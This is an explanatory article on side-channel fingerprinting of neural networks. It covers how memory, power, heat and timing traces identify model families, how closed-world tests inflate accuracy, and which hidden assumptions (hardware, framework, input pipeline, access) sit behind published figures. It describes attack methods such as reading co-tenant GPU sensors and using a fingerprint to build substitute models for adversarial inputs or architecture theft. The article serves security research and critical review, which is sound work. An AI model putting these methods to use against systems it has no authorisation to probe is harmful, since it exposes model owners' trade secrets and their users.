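# Closed-world assumptions in side-channel fingerprinting of AI models: how to judge them and what happens when they fail

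## What side-channel model fingerprinting is and what "closed world" means

Side-channel fingerprinting of AI models is a way to identify which neural network a computer is running without access to the network itself. The observer records a side channel, which is a measurable by-product of the computation such as memory use, power draw, heat or timing. A recording of a side channel over time is called a trace, and the observer compares it with traces of known networks. Fingerprinting means assigning a trace to one of a list of labels.

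The label is often a model family, a group of models that share a basic architecture (the arrangement of layers through which data passes). ResNet, for example, is a family of image classifiers whose variants, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, differ mainly in their number of layers. Published accuracies for identifying the family often reach 90% or more, but most come from closed-world tests, which include only models that the fingerprinting classifier was trained to recognize. What the accuracies mean depends heavily on this restriction.

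### Why a running network leaves a pattern

A trained network does much the same work in the same order every time it runs. The program loads the model's weights into memory and passes the input through the layers in sequence, and each type of layer uses a different mix of arithmetic and memory traffic. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) held a $3 sensor to the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. They could reconstruct the network from the cable's magnetic field because the layers run one after another.

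Memory use rises with the size of the model. Power use rises with activity, since a chip draws more current when more of its circuits switch, and heat follows power with a delay. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) describes how a chip near its temperature or power limit lowers its voltage and clock speed, so the workload affects clock speed too. Ordinary programs can often read these values, because the system needs them to protect the hardware. Running time can also reveal information about the model, because changes to a network's structure can alter it a great deal, according to *SoK*, a survey of physical side channels (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024).

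*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of such a pattern, measured on a laptop GPU running a small translation model. The model was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an encoder that reads the sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Power rose to 6 watts while the encoder worked, then climbed in steps to 20 watts as the decoder produced words one at a time from a lengthening sequence. A convolutional network, an older design common in image recognition, drew about 27.5 watts throughout.

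Variants of one model family repeat the same building blocks, so their traces tend to have a similar shape even when the scale differs. Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022), in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, saw this in memory use. Size alone does not always separate families. Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, studied devices that train a shared model and send their updates over a 5G network. An update takes roughly four bytes per parameter, so its volume reveals the model's size, but compact models from different families can be equally large. An attacker can then distinguish them by how long a device stays silent while it computes and how regularly the rounds repeat.

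Chaudhuri and colleagues group their image models into families by the company that published them. Google's vit-base and Meta's deit-base therefore count as different families, even though both have 12 layers, 12 attention heads and the same embedding size.

### From recording to label

Studies follow nearly the same procedure. The attacker first profiles the candidate models by running each one many times on a machine they control and recording traces. They label each trace with the model or family that produced it and train a classifier on the labeled traces. Then they record a new trace from the victim's machine through the same side channel, and the classifier assigns it a label.

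Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded 100 two-minute traces from each of eight public language models, taking seven readings a second. They trained a classifier on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest, and it named the right family 89% of the time on average. The "victim" in this experiment is the researchers' own held-out recordings. Testing this way is normal practice, but it introduces most of the assumptions.

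The best-documented use of knowing a model's family is in making adversarial inputs, which are images or texts altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's model builds these inputs on a substitute and hopes they also fool the victim. Patwari and colleagues attacked a DenseNet image classifier this way. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 28% when the substitutes came from the DenseNet family, but only to between 51% and 64% with other sets of substitutes. The DenseNet set included the victim's exact architecture, so the gap probably overstates how much knowing the family alone helps.

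The other goal is to learn the design itself. Companies treat architectures as trade secrets, and in the survey by Horváth and colleagues, every method for extracting a model's weights requires knowing the architecture first. A family name reveals little of this by itself, since a family such as T5 has a public design, but it narrows the search. After identifying the family, Chaudhuri and colleagues determined the number of layers and attention heads, then used those details to build a substitute translation model whose output closely matched the original's.

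NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs in that study, responded that operators should disable the power and temperature readings in more security-sensitive settings. Fingerprinting would also be of interest to inspectors of a future AI treaty, who would want it to work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current drawn by a single GPU and separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models absent from the training data. These categories are much coarser than model families, which presumably makes them easier to tell apart. Customers who buy access to a model have a related need to check that they are getting the one advertised. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the model's answers instead of a side channel, and matches models to their documented family 59.5% of the time, against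 18.4% by chance.

### Closed and open worlds

The distinction between closed and open worlds came from research on website fingerprinting, where an eavesdropper uses encrypted traffic to try to tell which site someone is visiting. Much of that work concerns Tor, a network that hides its users' browsing by relaying encrypted data through several computers. The eavesdropper cannot read the data but can see how much of it flows, when, and in which direction.

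*New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson, 2014) defines the closed world as a finite set of pages, typically 100 to 800 in studies up to then. The attacker trains on all of them, the victim loads one at random, and the attacker guesses which one it was. In the paper's open world, the victim may visit any site, and the attacker wants to know whether it was one of the few they care about. According to *How Unique is Your .onion?* (Overdorf, Juarez and colleagues, 2017), Panchenko and colleagues did the first open-world evaluation; earlier work had assumed a set of pages small enough to train on completely.

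Researchers later applied both terms to hardware side channels. *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel* (2018) identifies websites from activity in a processor's cache, its small, fast memory. Its closed-world test used 100 sites. To answer the common objection that no attacker has the complete list of sites in advance, its open-world test added 5,000 traces, each from a different site. Shuvo and colleagues make the same distinction for AI models. Their closed-world classifier chooses among three architecture families, and their open-world classifier adds a label, "Others", for background traffic and unseen workloads. The extra label turns a choice among N labels into a choice among N+1, as *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) describes for websites.

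In a closed-world test, every trace belongs to a label the classifier was trained on. An open-world test also includes traces from workloads outside those labels.

A closed-world classifier has no way to decline. Cai and colleagues write the best possible attacker's guess for a trace t as

guess(t) = the label w with the largest P(w) × P(t | w)

where P(w) is how often label w occurs and P(t | w) is how likely w is to produce that trace. Some label always has the largest product, however small it is. Suppose a trace from an unknown model has a one-in-a-million likelihood under ResNet and two in a hundred million under each of two other families, with all three equally common. The trace fits nothing on the list. Divide each product by their total, as classifiers commonly do to get scores that add up to one, and ResNet comes out at about 96%. A high confidence score therefore does not show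 that the right answer was on the list. To refuse, a classifier needs something extra, such as an "Others" label or a minimum quality of fit.

### Reading the scores

A confusion matrix counts how often the classifier guessed each label for each true label. Here is an invented example with 100 traces from each of three image-model families.

| True family | Guess: ResNet | Guess: DenseNet | Guess: VGG |
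|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| DenseNet | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| VGG | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, here 240 of 300, or 80%. Recall is the share of one label's traces that the classifier identifies correctly, calculated from that label's row. The classifier identified 80 of the 100 ResNet traces, so recall for ResNet is 80%. Precision is the share of guesses of one label that are right, calculated from that label's column. The classifier guessed ResNet 110 times and was right 80 times, so precision for ResNet is 73%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.76 for ResNet. Many studies report macro F1, the plain average of F1 over the labels, which is 0.80 here.

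Chance level is the accuracy you would get by guessing, one in three in this example. It depends on the number of labels. Cai and colleagues cite a defence that cut the best attack to a 5% success rate, which is still well above the roughly 0.7% that random guessing would get with 128 pages to choose from. Uneven labels also change the baseline. Four of the eight language models in *Energon* belong to the T5 family, so a classifier that always answered "T5" would be right half the time. The 89% is still a strong result, but it should be compared with 50%, rather than the 25% that would apply if there were four equally common families.

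Average accuracy can also hide large differences between sites. Overdorf and colleagues tested three classifiers on 482 onion services, which are sites reachable only through Tor, and found an average accuracy of about 80%. The classifiers recognised 47% of the sites more than 95% of the time, and 16% of them less than half the time. The operator of a particular site, or the owner of a particular model, should look at the accuracy for that site or model rather than the average.

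A side channel can also leak a lot of information when the classifier's accuracy is low. For example, a classifier that keeps confusing ResNet with DenseNet has still ruled out every other candidate. *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (Li, Guo and Hopper, 2018) calculates the range of leakage possible at a given accuracy, in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the list of candidates. With 100 equally likely sites, that range is only 0.33 bits wide at 95% accuracy. At 5% accuracy, it runs from 0.06 to 6.36 bits, and the upper figure is nearly enough to identify one site out of the 100.

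The matrix above has no row for models outside the three families, so a closed-world test can't measure the precision lost when such models appear. Suppose we add 100 traces from a fourth family. The classifier must assign each one to one of the original three. If it labels 60 of them ResNet, precision for ResNet drops from 73% to 47% (80 correct out of 170), while recall stays at 80%.

### The case for closed-world tests, and the complaint

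One reason to run closed-world experiments is to compare classifiers. If two classifiers are tested on the same traces and labels, a difference in score reflects the classifiers. Open-world scores also depend on which unknown workloads the experimenter picked and how readily the classifier refuses to assign a label. Cai and colleagues accept that closed-world experiments cannot show whether an attack would succeed in the real world, but defend them as a way to rank methods. They point to earlier work that turned closed-world attacks into open-world ones, in which the better closed-world attack was also the better open-world attack. *Automated Website Fingerprinting through Deep Learning* (2017) and *RegulaTor* (2020) take much the same position.

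This holds only within one world, though. In figures collected by Cai and colleagues, the same attack on Tor identified 83.7% of page loads when there were 100 sites and 50.6% when there were 800. Comparing a ten-family study with a three-family study by accuracy alone is therefore partly a comparison of how many families each included.

The other reason to use a closed world is to test defences, since a defence that holds there should hold when the attacker knows less. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *WFDefProxy*, call it the worst case for the person under observation, because the attacker knows every possible destination. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) likewise justifies using it to judge defences because the attacker works in nearly perfect conditions.

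That argument seems right, but a closed world is the worst case only in what the attacker knows, and a better classifier can still defeat the defence. This happened to WTF-PAD, which was once a candidate for deployment in Tor. Gong and colleagues recount that a later deep-learning attack got past it with over 90% accuracy in a closed world of 95 sites. The converse of the argument also doesn't hold, because a defence that fails in a closed world may still be good enough outside it.

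Critics of closed-world tests mostly object to how people interpret them. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* describes the tests as meant to simulate people who use Tor only to visit a small set of censored pages. Few users fit that description. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) objected that highly effective attacks relied on assumptions of this kind, which do not necessarily hold in practice.

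The closed-world assumption is sometimes close to true. Overdorf and colleagues chose a closed world for onion services because there are few enough of them for an attacker to record them all. A device that can only run one of a handful of known models would be a similar case. Whether a given device is like that depends on the device and can't be determined from an accuracy figure.

The two readings are easy to confuse. After examining a small set of transformers, Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that power and temperature patterns "can uniquely differentiate them from other models". Their classifier could sort eight language models into four families. Given a ninth model from another family, it would still have to assign it to one of those four.

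## Writing down what a study assumes

An accuracy figure holds for the conditions under which the researchers recorded their traces. Authors state some of these conditions in a threat model, the part of the paper that sets out what the attacker knows and can do. Others appear only as settings in the description of the experiment, so the reader has to look for them. The study of image classifiers by Patwari and colleagues is good to practise on because they state their main assumptions openly and describe the set-up in detail.

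### What Patwari and colleagues state

The attacker knows what type of device the victim uses and can buy one. The victim's device runs only one neural network at a time, with no background processes. The network belongs to a family that the attacker already knows.

Patwari and colleagues justify assuming that a device runs a single network by pointing out that small devices have little spare computing power and usually do one job. They justify assuming that the network belongs to a known family by pointing out that developers often reuse published models. Both reasons are plausible, but they give no count of what real devices run.

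A reader should compare each statement with what the researchers actually did. For instance, the threat model lists seven families but the experiments use eight, which is harmless. The difference in hardware matters more. The threat model assumes that the attacker owns a device of the same type as the victim's, but in the experiment the training and test traces both come from the attacker's device, and no second device is used as the victim's. The 99% accuracy in the abstract was therefore measured under a stricter condition than the one in the threat model.

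### The experiment behind the 99%

The device was a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with 4 GB of memory. Its CPU and GPU share that memory, so total memory use includes what the GPU has loaded. The device comes with a monitoring tool that reports memory use and the load on both processors without requiring administrator rights.

Patwari and colleagues recorded 400 traces for each of eight model families (AlexNet, DenseNet, Inception, MobileNet, ResNet, ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet and VGG), or 3,200 in all. For each trace, a short program loaded an image and a model with its published weights, then classified the image. They trained a classifier on 80% of the traces and tested it on the other 640. With eight equally common families, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

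The programs took different lengths of time to finish, and the classifier needs traces of equal length, so the researchers kept only the middle of each trace. They tried windows from 1.5 to 8 seconds and chose 8. Accuracy was much lower below 3 seconds and levelled off at 99% with 7 or 8. On 640 traces, 99% means about six mistakes. They chose the window using the same test traces that produced the final score, which tends to inflate the score. The effect is probably small here because accuracy had already stopped rising.

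Memory use was the most informative signal. A classifier given only memory use reached 98.3%, against 94.2% for GPU load alone and 89.2% for processor load alone. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on anything that changes how a program uses memory, since it could disrupt the attack.

One such thing is the memory that the operating system itself occupies, which varies from machine to machine. The researchers removed this dependence by rescaling every trace to run from 0 to 1:

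scaled reading = (reading − lowest reading) ÷ (highest reading − lowest reading)

A trace that climbs from 1,000 to 1,800 MB and one that climbs from 1,300 to 2,100 MB look the same afterwards if they climb in the same way, so the classifier receives the shape of the memory use but not its absolute size. Details like this also belong on the list because they show which conditions the attack does not depend on.

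The eight family labels in this test cover only twelve models. ResNet has three, VGG and DenseNet have two each, and the other five families have one each. All twelve models appear in both the training and the test traces, so for the five single-model families, the classifier only had to recognize new runs of a program after training on many other runs of it. The researchers tested unseen variants separately.

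### Assumptions hidden in the settings

You can find a study's unstated assumptions by listing every setting that stayed the same across all the traces. A classifier can learn to ignore a difference only if its training traces contain that difference. If every training trace comes from one version of one program, the classifier has not learned what traces from other versions look like.

Most constants don't matter. A constant becomes a problem when changing it would alter the trace about as much as switching to another model family would. Five constants are worth checking in nearly any study of this kind.

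The software framework is the library that turns a model into instructions for the hardware. Papers usually name it in the implementation section, but sometimes readers can only infer it from the collection where the researchers got their models. Patwari and colleagues used PyTorch for their main experiment. They later repeated it with TensorFlow, the other widely used framework at the time, and reached 99.1%.

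A *fixed* classifier is trained under the original conditions and tested unchanged under new ones, while a *retrained* classifier learns from traces recorded under the new conditions. The TensorFlow figure comes from a retrained classifier that had only four families to choose from. It shows that the attack can work on TensorFlow if the attacker knows to expect it. We don't yet know how the PyTorch classifier would perform on TensorFlow traces, but there is some reason to expect it to do poorly. Several VGG and ResNet models that ran on the Nano under PyTorch ran out of memory under TensorFlow, so the same model on the same device can evidently have a quite different memory trace.

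Power measurements support the same conclusion. *Hydra* (Taherin, Taghipour Anvari and colleagues, 2026), which was not a study of attacks, compared frameworks for running language models on Jetson devices. On a Jetson AGX Orin, which is much more powerful than the Jetson Nano, Qwen2.5-1.5B drew 16.2 watts while generating text under Hugging Face Transformers and 35.4 watts under llama.cpp, a leaner framework. Both runs stored the model's weights as 16-bit numbers. A model twice the size drew 20.9 watts under Transformers, so changing the framework raised power draw about four times as much as doubling the model size did.

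This is because Transformers gives the main processor work between one word and the next, while the GPU waits. llama.cpp removes most of that work and keeps the GPU busy. With larger models, the GPU idles less under Transformers, so the two frameworks look more alike. The number format also affects power draw, in ways that are hard to predict. Under llama.cpp, Taherin and colleagues measured 34.9 watts with roughly 8 bits per weight, 42.8 with 6 and 39.9 with 4. A study that fingerprints models from power readings should therefore report both the framework and the number format.

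The power mode is listed in the device specifications. Patwari and colleagues ran the Nano in its 10-watt mode, though it also has a 5-watt mode that would suit a device running on a battery. They also turned on a performance setting that locks the chips at their highest clock speeds. They report that without this setting memory use follows a similar pattern and mainly the running time changes, but they give no accuracy for that case. A change in running time could still lower the accuracy, because the classifier uses eight seconds from the middle of the run, and if the program runs more slowly, those eight seconds will cover a different part of it.

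Authors sometimes mention such a choice in passing. Patwari and colleagues, for example, kept another of their devices in its default mode "to avoid testing the various power modes". Such remarks are easy to miss but useful to a reviewer. In studies of larger GPUs, the settings to look for are clock limits, power caps and the temperature at which each recording starts.

The input pipeline covers what goes into the model and how the surrounding program handles it. This information tends to be scattered across the sections on implementation, data and preprocessing. All the programs in the Nano experiment had the same structure and processed one image from ImageNet. Each recording covered a complete run, including loading the model. A security camera might load its model once and then run for weeks, so an attacker who started recording later would miss the loading.

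The researchers did test one change of pipeline with a fixed classifier. They switched to CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, and replaced the last layer of each model so that it chose among 10 categories instead of 1,000. Accuracy on models from the training set fell to 71.7%. Because the images and the models changed together, the drop can't be attributed to either alone. It also varied so much by model family that the owners of an AlexNet and a VGG would draw opposite conclusions from the experiment. The classifier got every AlexNet trace wrong, but its accuracy on the other six families tested was about 84%, if all seven were equally common. Inception was left out because it cannot take such small images.

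For language models, input length is worth checking separately. Taherin and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens (word fragments). GPU use rose from 54% to 81% while the small Qwen model processed the prompt, but only from 29% to 33% while it generated its answer. Longer answers mostly made the run longer. A classifier trained on short prompts might therefore still recognize the generation phase of a run with a long prompt, although the study did not test any classifier.

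How often each family occurs is usually easy to find, since most papers have a table of the data. Accuracy depends on this mix:

accuracy = sum over all families of (share of traces from the family × recall for the family)

In the invented example from the previous section, recall was 80% for ResNet, 70% for DenseNet and 90% for VGG, so accuracy is 80% if the three have equal shares. If 80% of the devices ran DenseNet and 10% ran each of the others, the same classifier would be right 73% of the time. Equal numbers, such as the 400 traces per family here, are a sensible choice for an experiment but are unlikely to match what people run. AlexNet, which is old, and MobileNet, which was designed for small devices, count equally toward the 99%.

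Finally, the description of the attacker's capabilities should explain how the attacker can read the victim's statistics. In this study, the attacker either logs in to the device remotely or gets a malicious app installed on it. The attack needs no physical access or administrator rights, which is an advantage over many other attacks, but the attacker must already be able to run software on the victim's device. A reviewer might ask whether such an attacker could identify the model more simply, for example from a model file that other users can read. Patwari and colleagues compare their method only with other side-channel attacks.

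The countermeasures section is another good place to look for access assumptions, because each proposed defence removes something the attack requires. One proposal here is to let only administrators use the monitoring tool, which would leave the attacker in the threat model with no trace to classify.

### A precedent for keeping such a list

In their survey of physical side-channel attacks, Horváth and colleagues list the assumptions of 27 studies in a single table, separating those that every attack needs from those that depend on the attacker's goal. Every attack in the survey assumes that the attacker is close to the hardware, that the hardware has no countermeasures, and that the attacker owns a profiling device identical to the victim's. Seven of the twelve attacks that try to recover only the architecture also require the attacker to know the input's dimensions and values, which is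 a much stronger condition than using the same kind of images.

The survey also includes an experiment on what happens when an assumption is wrong. Image models slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture, and all the architecture attacks in the survey assume that these grids are square. Horváth and colleagues recorded the electromagnetic traces of two layers, one with a 1×4 kernel and one with a 2×2 kernel. The traces looked very similar, so an attacker who considered only square kernels could easily take the 1×4 kernel for a square one and have no sign of the mistake. The timing differed slightly, though, and an attacker who had recorded both shapes beforehand could have used that difference to tell them apart. Relaxing an assumption can therefore take fairly little work once somebody has noticed it.

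### Applying the list to two later studies

The same list works for studies of other models and other side channels. *LLM-FIN* (2024) moves the memory-based approach from image classifiers to language models on small devices and reports over 95% accuracy in assigning known models to their families. Chaudhuri and colleagues, whose eight language models appeared in the previous section, used the power and temperature of a data-center GPU. The table compares their main closed-world result with the information in the *LLM-FIN* abstract.

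| Assumption | *LLM-FIN* (abstract) | Chaudhuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Known hardware | Edge and embedded devices; type unspecified | NVIDIA A40 for both training and testing |
| One model at a time | Unspecified | Yes; separate tests add other work |
| Known family | Yes, for the 95% figure | Yes |
| Software framework | Unspecified | Models from Hugging Face; framework unspecified |
| Power and temperature | Unspecified | Start at 28°C after cooling; clock settings unspecified |
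| Input pipeline | Unspecified | Two minutes of inference; input text unspecified |
| Equally common families | Unspecified | No; half the traces come from T5 |
| Access to statistics | Can read memory use on a secured device | Can read GPU power and temperature from another virtual machine |
| Families | Number unspecified | Four, covering eight models |
| Accuracy | Over 95% | 89% on average, 95% at best |

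The gaps in the middle column are understandable, since an abstract has little room for experimental settings, but they make the 95% figure less useful. Readers need the number of families to work out a chance level to compare with 95%, and the number of models per family to know how much variety each label covers. The abstract also describes memory use as one of the few readings available on a secured device. This is an assumption about access, and it would fail on a device whose owner had adopted the countermeasure that Patwari and colleagues suggest.

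Chaudhuri and colleagues state their known-family assumption only in the discussion near the end of the paper, so someone who read just the threat model would miss it. They explain there that the most popular transformers share a core set of design choices and that they trained their classifiers to detect those known patterns.

Their two accuracy figures come from the same experiment. The researchers divided 800 traces into five parts of 160, tested on each part in turn and trained on the rest. Accuracy averaged 89%, or about 142 correct answers per round, and reached 95%, or 152 correct, in the best round. The introduction highlights the 95%, but the average is the better estimate because the best round was partly due to a lucky division of the data. A parallel experiment with eight image models shows a similar gap, with 84.75% on average and 91.25% at best.

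The word "family" is the weakest part of the result. T5 contributes four models and Meta two, but the MarianMT and Google families contain one model each, so naming either family is the same as naming its model. The classifier never had to learn what two MarianMT models have in common, so the 89% figure doesn't show whether it would recognize a second one. The "Google" label is especially misleading because Google also developed T5, yet the label covers only the translation model madlad400-3b-mt. A reader can catch this by counting the models under each label before looking at any accuracy figure.

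The starting temperature raises a different problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues let the GPU cool before each recording because a hot chip draws more power, which would distort the trace. They say a real attacker would not need to wait for cooling, since the victim's model would be running continuously. But a GPU that runs continuously is already warm, and they trained the classifier on traces recorded as the GPU warmed up from 28°C. The paper reports no test with a warm start.

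The access assumption, as the paper describes it, looks doubtful. The attacker and the victim are customers of the same cloud provider, with separate virtual machines that share one GPU through Multi-Instance GPU, an NVIDIA feature that divides a card into isolated parts. The attacker reads the card's power and temperature from inside their own virtual machine. However, NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*, which lists the cards that offer this feature, does not include the A40 that the researchers used.

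NVIDIA's documentation for its virtual GPU software raises a second difficulty. The *Virtual GPU Software Management SDK User Guide* for version 16 states that a program querying a virtual GPU's temperature or power draw from inside a virtual machine receives the result "not supported". NVIDIA's more recent *Monitoring GPU Performance* states that the standard monitoring tool, when run inside a virtual machine, reports usage statistics for the GPUs assigned to that machine.

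This doesn't rule out the attack, because providers can share GPUs in other ways, some of which may leave the sensors readable. When NVIDIA advised operators to disable these readings, it listed Multi-Instance GPU among the sensitive settings, which suggests that some installations expose them. The 89% measures how well the classifier does once it has the readings. Showing that one cloud customer can get them from another customer's work would take a separate demonstration, on a card and configuration that match the threat model.

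## Checking the known-hardware assumption

A fingerprinting attacker normally has to know what hardware the victim uses, because the training traces should come from the same type of machine. Some studies respond to this limitation by describing their attack as "portable", but the term is used for three quite different claims.

A claim that a fingerprinting attack works on more than one device can mean different things. In *retraining*, the attack works on a new device after the attacker records new traces there and trains a new classifier. In *pooled training*, a single classifier trained on traces from several devices works on each of them. The most demanding claim is *transfer*, where a fixed classifier works on a device that supplied none of its training traces.

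| Claim | Trained on | Tested on | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Device B | Device B | The victim has device B |
| Pooled training | Devices A and B | Each of A and B | The victim has A or B |
| Transfer | Device A | Device B | Only that B is not too different from A |

An attack can score close to 100% when retrained on a new device and still fail completely when transferred to that device without retraining. A reviewer should check which device produced the training traces to see whether a study supports a claim about retraining or about transfer.

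### Retraining on new boards

Patwari and colleagues call an attack portable if the same pipeline does about as well on a new platform. They use "robustness" for tests of the original classifier under new conditions. Their hardware results measure portability, because they recorded the same models again and trained new classifiers when they moved from the Jetson Nano to two more powerful NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2. Accuracy on seen variants was 98.5% on the NX and 98.9% on the TX2.

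Every figure below comes from a classifier trained and tested on the same board.

| Readings used | Nano | Xavier NX | TX2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Memory use only | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| GPU load only | 94.2% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Processor load only | 89.2% | 83.2% | 90.8% |

Memory use is the best single reading on all three boards. Processor load does worst on the NX, perhaps because only two of that board's six cores are active in its default mode, so the classifier gets two processor readings instead of the four it gets on the Nano.

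The researchers also had to shorten the window from the middle 8 seconds of each trace to the middle 4.5, because programs finish sooner on the faster boards. They conclude that an attacker has to know the target device and "build a new classifier targeting that device".

This takes the attacker little time. If the NX data set was as large as the Nano's, training took 2,560 traces of at least 4.5 seconds each, or a little over three hours of recording. The results are good evidence that memory fingerprinting works beyond the Nano, at least on other Jetson boards, which all share one memory design and one monitoring tool. But Patwari and colleagues never tested the Nano classifier on traces from the other two boards, so their study has no results on transfer between boards.

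### What changes from one device to another

Memory layout probably matters most for an attack that relies on memory use. A Jetson's total memory use includes what the GPU has loaded, but a server's GPU usually has its own memory. On such a server, the main-memory reading would show little of the GPU's work, so a classifier trained on a Jetson would in effect receive a different quantity as input.

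Clock speed stretches or compresses the trace. Suppose a program takes 12 seconds on one device and 6 on another. The middle 8 seconds cover two thirds of the run on the slower device, but the entire run plus two seconds of idling on the faster one. Rescaling each reading to a range of 0 to 1, as Patwari and colleagues do, corrects for differences in how much memory a device uses but not in how long the program takes. An attacker could stretch the trace to compensate, but only roughly, because loading a model depends on the storage and running it depends on the GPU, and the two may not speed up by the same factor.

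The number of processor cores determines how many load readings a trace contains at each moment. A classifier that expects two processor loads can't take a trace with four unless the attacker first combines or discards some of them.

Sampling intervals also differ between devices. Patwari and colleagues asked the Jetson's monitoring tool for a reading every millisecond but got one about every 1.6 milliseconds, which NVIDIA does not mention. Their 8-second window therefore holds about 5,000 readings, compared with eight at the tool's default rate of one per second. An attacker who moves to another device has to measure the real interval again, because the classifier treats its readings as evenly spaced.

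Even after the attacker corrects for all this, which families look alike may depend on the device. DenseNet's memory use resembles Inception's on the Nano but ResNet's on the NX, so a classifier that has learned to separate DenseNet from Inception may still confuse DenseNet with ResNet on the NX. Accuracy on unseen variants also varied from board to board.

### One classifier for two phones

The clearest example of pooled training comes from phones. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAgent, a system that uses a language model to search for side channels that an ordinary iPhone app can read, such as the amount of free disk space or the time the GPU takes to finish a small task. The main test was to identify which of 100 websites someone was visiting. The same test design would work equally well for fingerprinting AI models.

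Xu and colleagues first assumed that the attacker knew the victim had an iPhone 14. A classifier trained only on that phone was 96.7% accurate. They then trained one classifier on traces from both an iPhone 13 and an iPhone 14, which scored 95.3% on the iPhone 14 and 95.0% on the iPhone 13. Accuracy on the iPhone 14 was therefore 1.4 percentage points lower when the attacker didn't know which of the two phones the victim had. The iPhone 13 has no single-phone score for comparison.

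The loss in accuracy was larger when the researchers excluded every side channel known from earlier work. Accuracy on the iPhone 14 fell from 90.1% to 86.0%, while the iPhone 13 scored 89.6%. Xu and colleagues report an average loss of close to 2%, but that average compares the iPhone 13 with a baseline from the iPhone 14. Comparing the iPhone 14 with its own baseline gives a loss of 4.1 points.

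They call this a "black-box" setting because the attacker does not know the victim's device, and they conclude that the attack "can successfully transfer across closely related hardware platforms". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the attacker knows that the device is one of two and has trained on both. Testing the same classifier on a third phone would have shown whether it had learned anything general about iPhones.

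Pooled training is still useful to an attacker. Many products come in a few hardware versions, and someone who owns one of each doesn't need to work out which version the victim has. The two phones ran different versions of iOS, 15.3 and 16.3, so the classifier also worked despite a difference in software.

### A fixed classifier on an unfamiliar device

Researchers who attack cryptographic hardware have worked on transfer for longer. In a profiled attack, the attacker studies a copy of the victim's chip to learn how its power draw or electromagnetic emissions depend on its secret key, then uses this knowledge to attack the victim's chip. *Mind the Portability* (Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) points out that much of the research had used a single device as both copy and victim, and examines what happens when the two are separate devices.

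*Mind the Portability* reports that ignoring differences between devices led to overestimating attack efficiency, easily by an order of magnitude. Efficiency in this field usually means how few traces the attacker needs to recover the key, so the finding can't be converted into a number of percentage points for a fingerprinting study. It does show that nominally identical devices can differ enough to matter. Wu, Won and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation Analysis for Multi-Device Deep Learning-Based Physical Side-Channel Analysis*, attribute the problem to variations in the hardware and in the measurement setup.

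Bhasin and colleagues propose the Multiple Device Model, which builds variation between devices into the profiling stage, but Wu and colleagues note that an attacker may struggle to obtain the several devices it requires. Many later methods adapt the classifier using unlabeled traces from the victim's device, so the attacker needs access to that device while still preparing the attack. *s-MDM* (2026) is intended to avoid both requirements by generating artificial traces that imitate the variation between devices. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) describes the gap between same-device and cross-device attacks as shrinking, though it had not yet closed.

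How far this applies to AI models is debatable. Recovering a key depends on very small differences in a signal, whereas model families can differ enough to see on a plot of memory use. Family fingerprints should therefore be less sensitive to variation between two units of the same product, especially if the attack reads memory use, which depends mostly on software. But a Nano and an NX differ far more than two units of the same product do.

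Direct tests of transfer across hardware are rare for AI models, but *InferNet* (2023) includes one. It identifies a network's architecture from an aggregate profile, which summarizes the GPU's activity over a run. The training profiles came from one of two NVIDIA cards, a Quadro RTX 8000 or a Tesla T4, and the test profiles came from the other. The aim was to identify the exact architecture, which is harder than identifying its family.

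| Classifier | Trained on Quadro, tested on Tesla | Trained on Tesla, tested on Quadro |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 71.4% | 74.6% |
| Neural network | 10.7% | 12% |

Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats each measurement as independent evidence, kept most of its usefulness on the other card, while the neural network lost nearly all of it. Simplicity alone doesn't explain the difference, because logistic regression, also simple, reached only 34.1% from Quadro to Tesla. The profiles clearly contained information that carried over between the cards, but some classifiers had learned to rely on details that did not. A reviewer should therefore be careful with a transfer test that uses only one classifier, because if it fails, another classifier might have succeeded on the same measurements.

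*InferNet* concludes that the profile is a hardware-agnostic side channel "within an architectural generation". Both cards belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation, so the result doesn't show that the same holds across generations. It also concerns profiles of a whole run, so it can't replace a test of memory or power traces, where the order and timing of events matter.

### Software and network conditions

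The same three claims apply to software. In the Nano experiments, the 71.7% with smaller images and new output layers is a transfer result, while the 99.1% on TensorFlow is a retraining result, so the gap between them does not show that changing the framework harms the attack less than changing the images.

In the test that gave the 71.7% result, the classifier failed on AlexNet and often mistook DenseNets for Inception models and MobileNets for ShuffleNets, probably because the models in each pair are similar in size. It still identified ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet and VGG well. Patwari and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knew the victim's image size or output labels could record training traces to match, but they leave this for future work. The idea seems plausible, though the attacker would again have to retrain the classifier.

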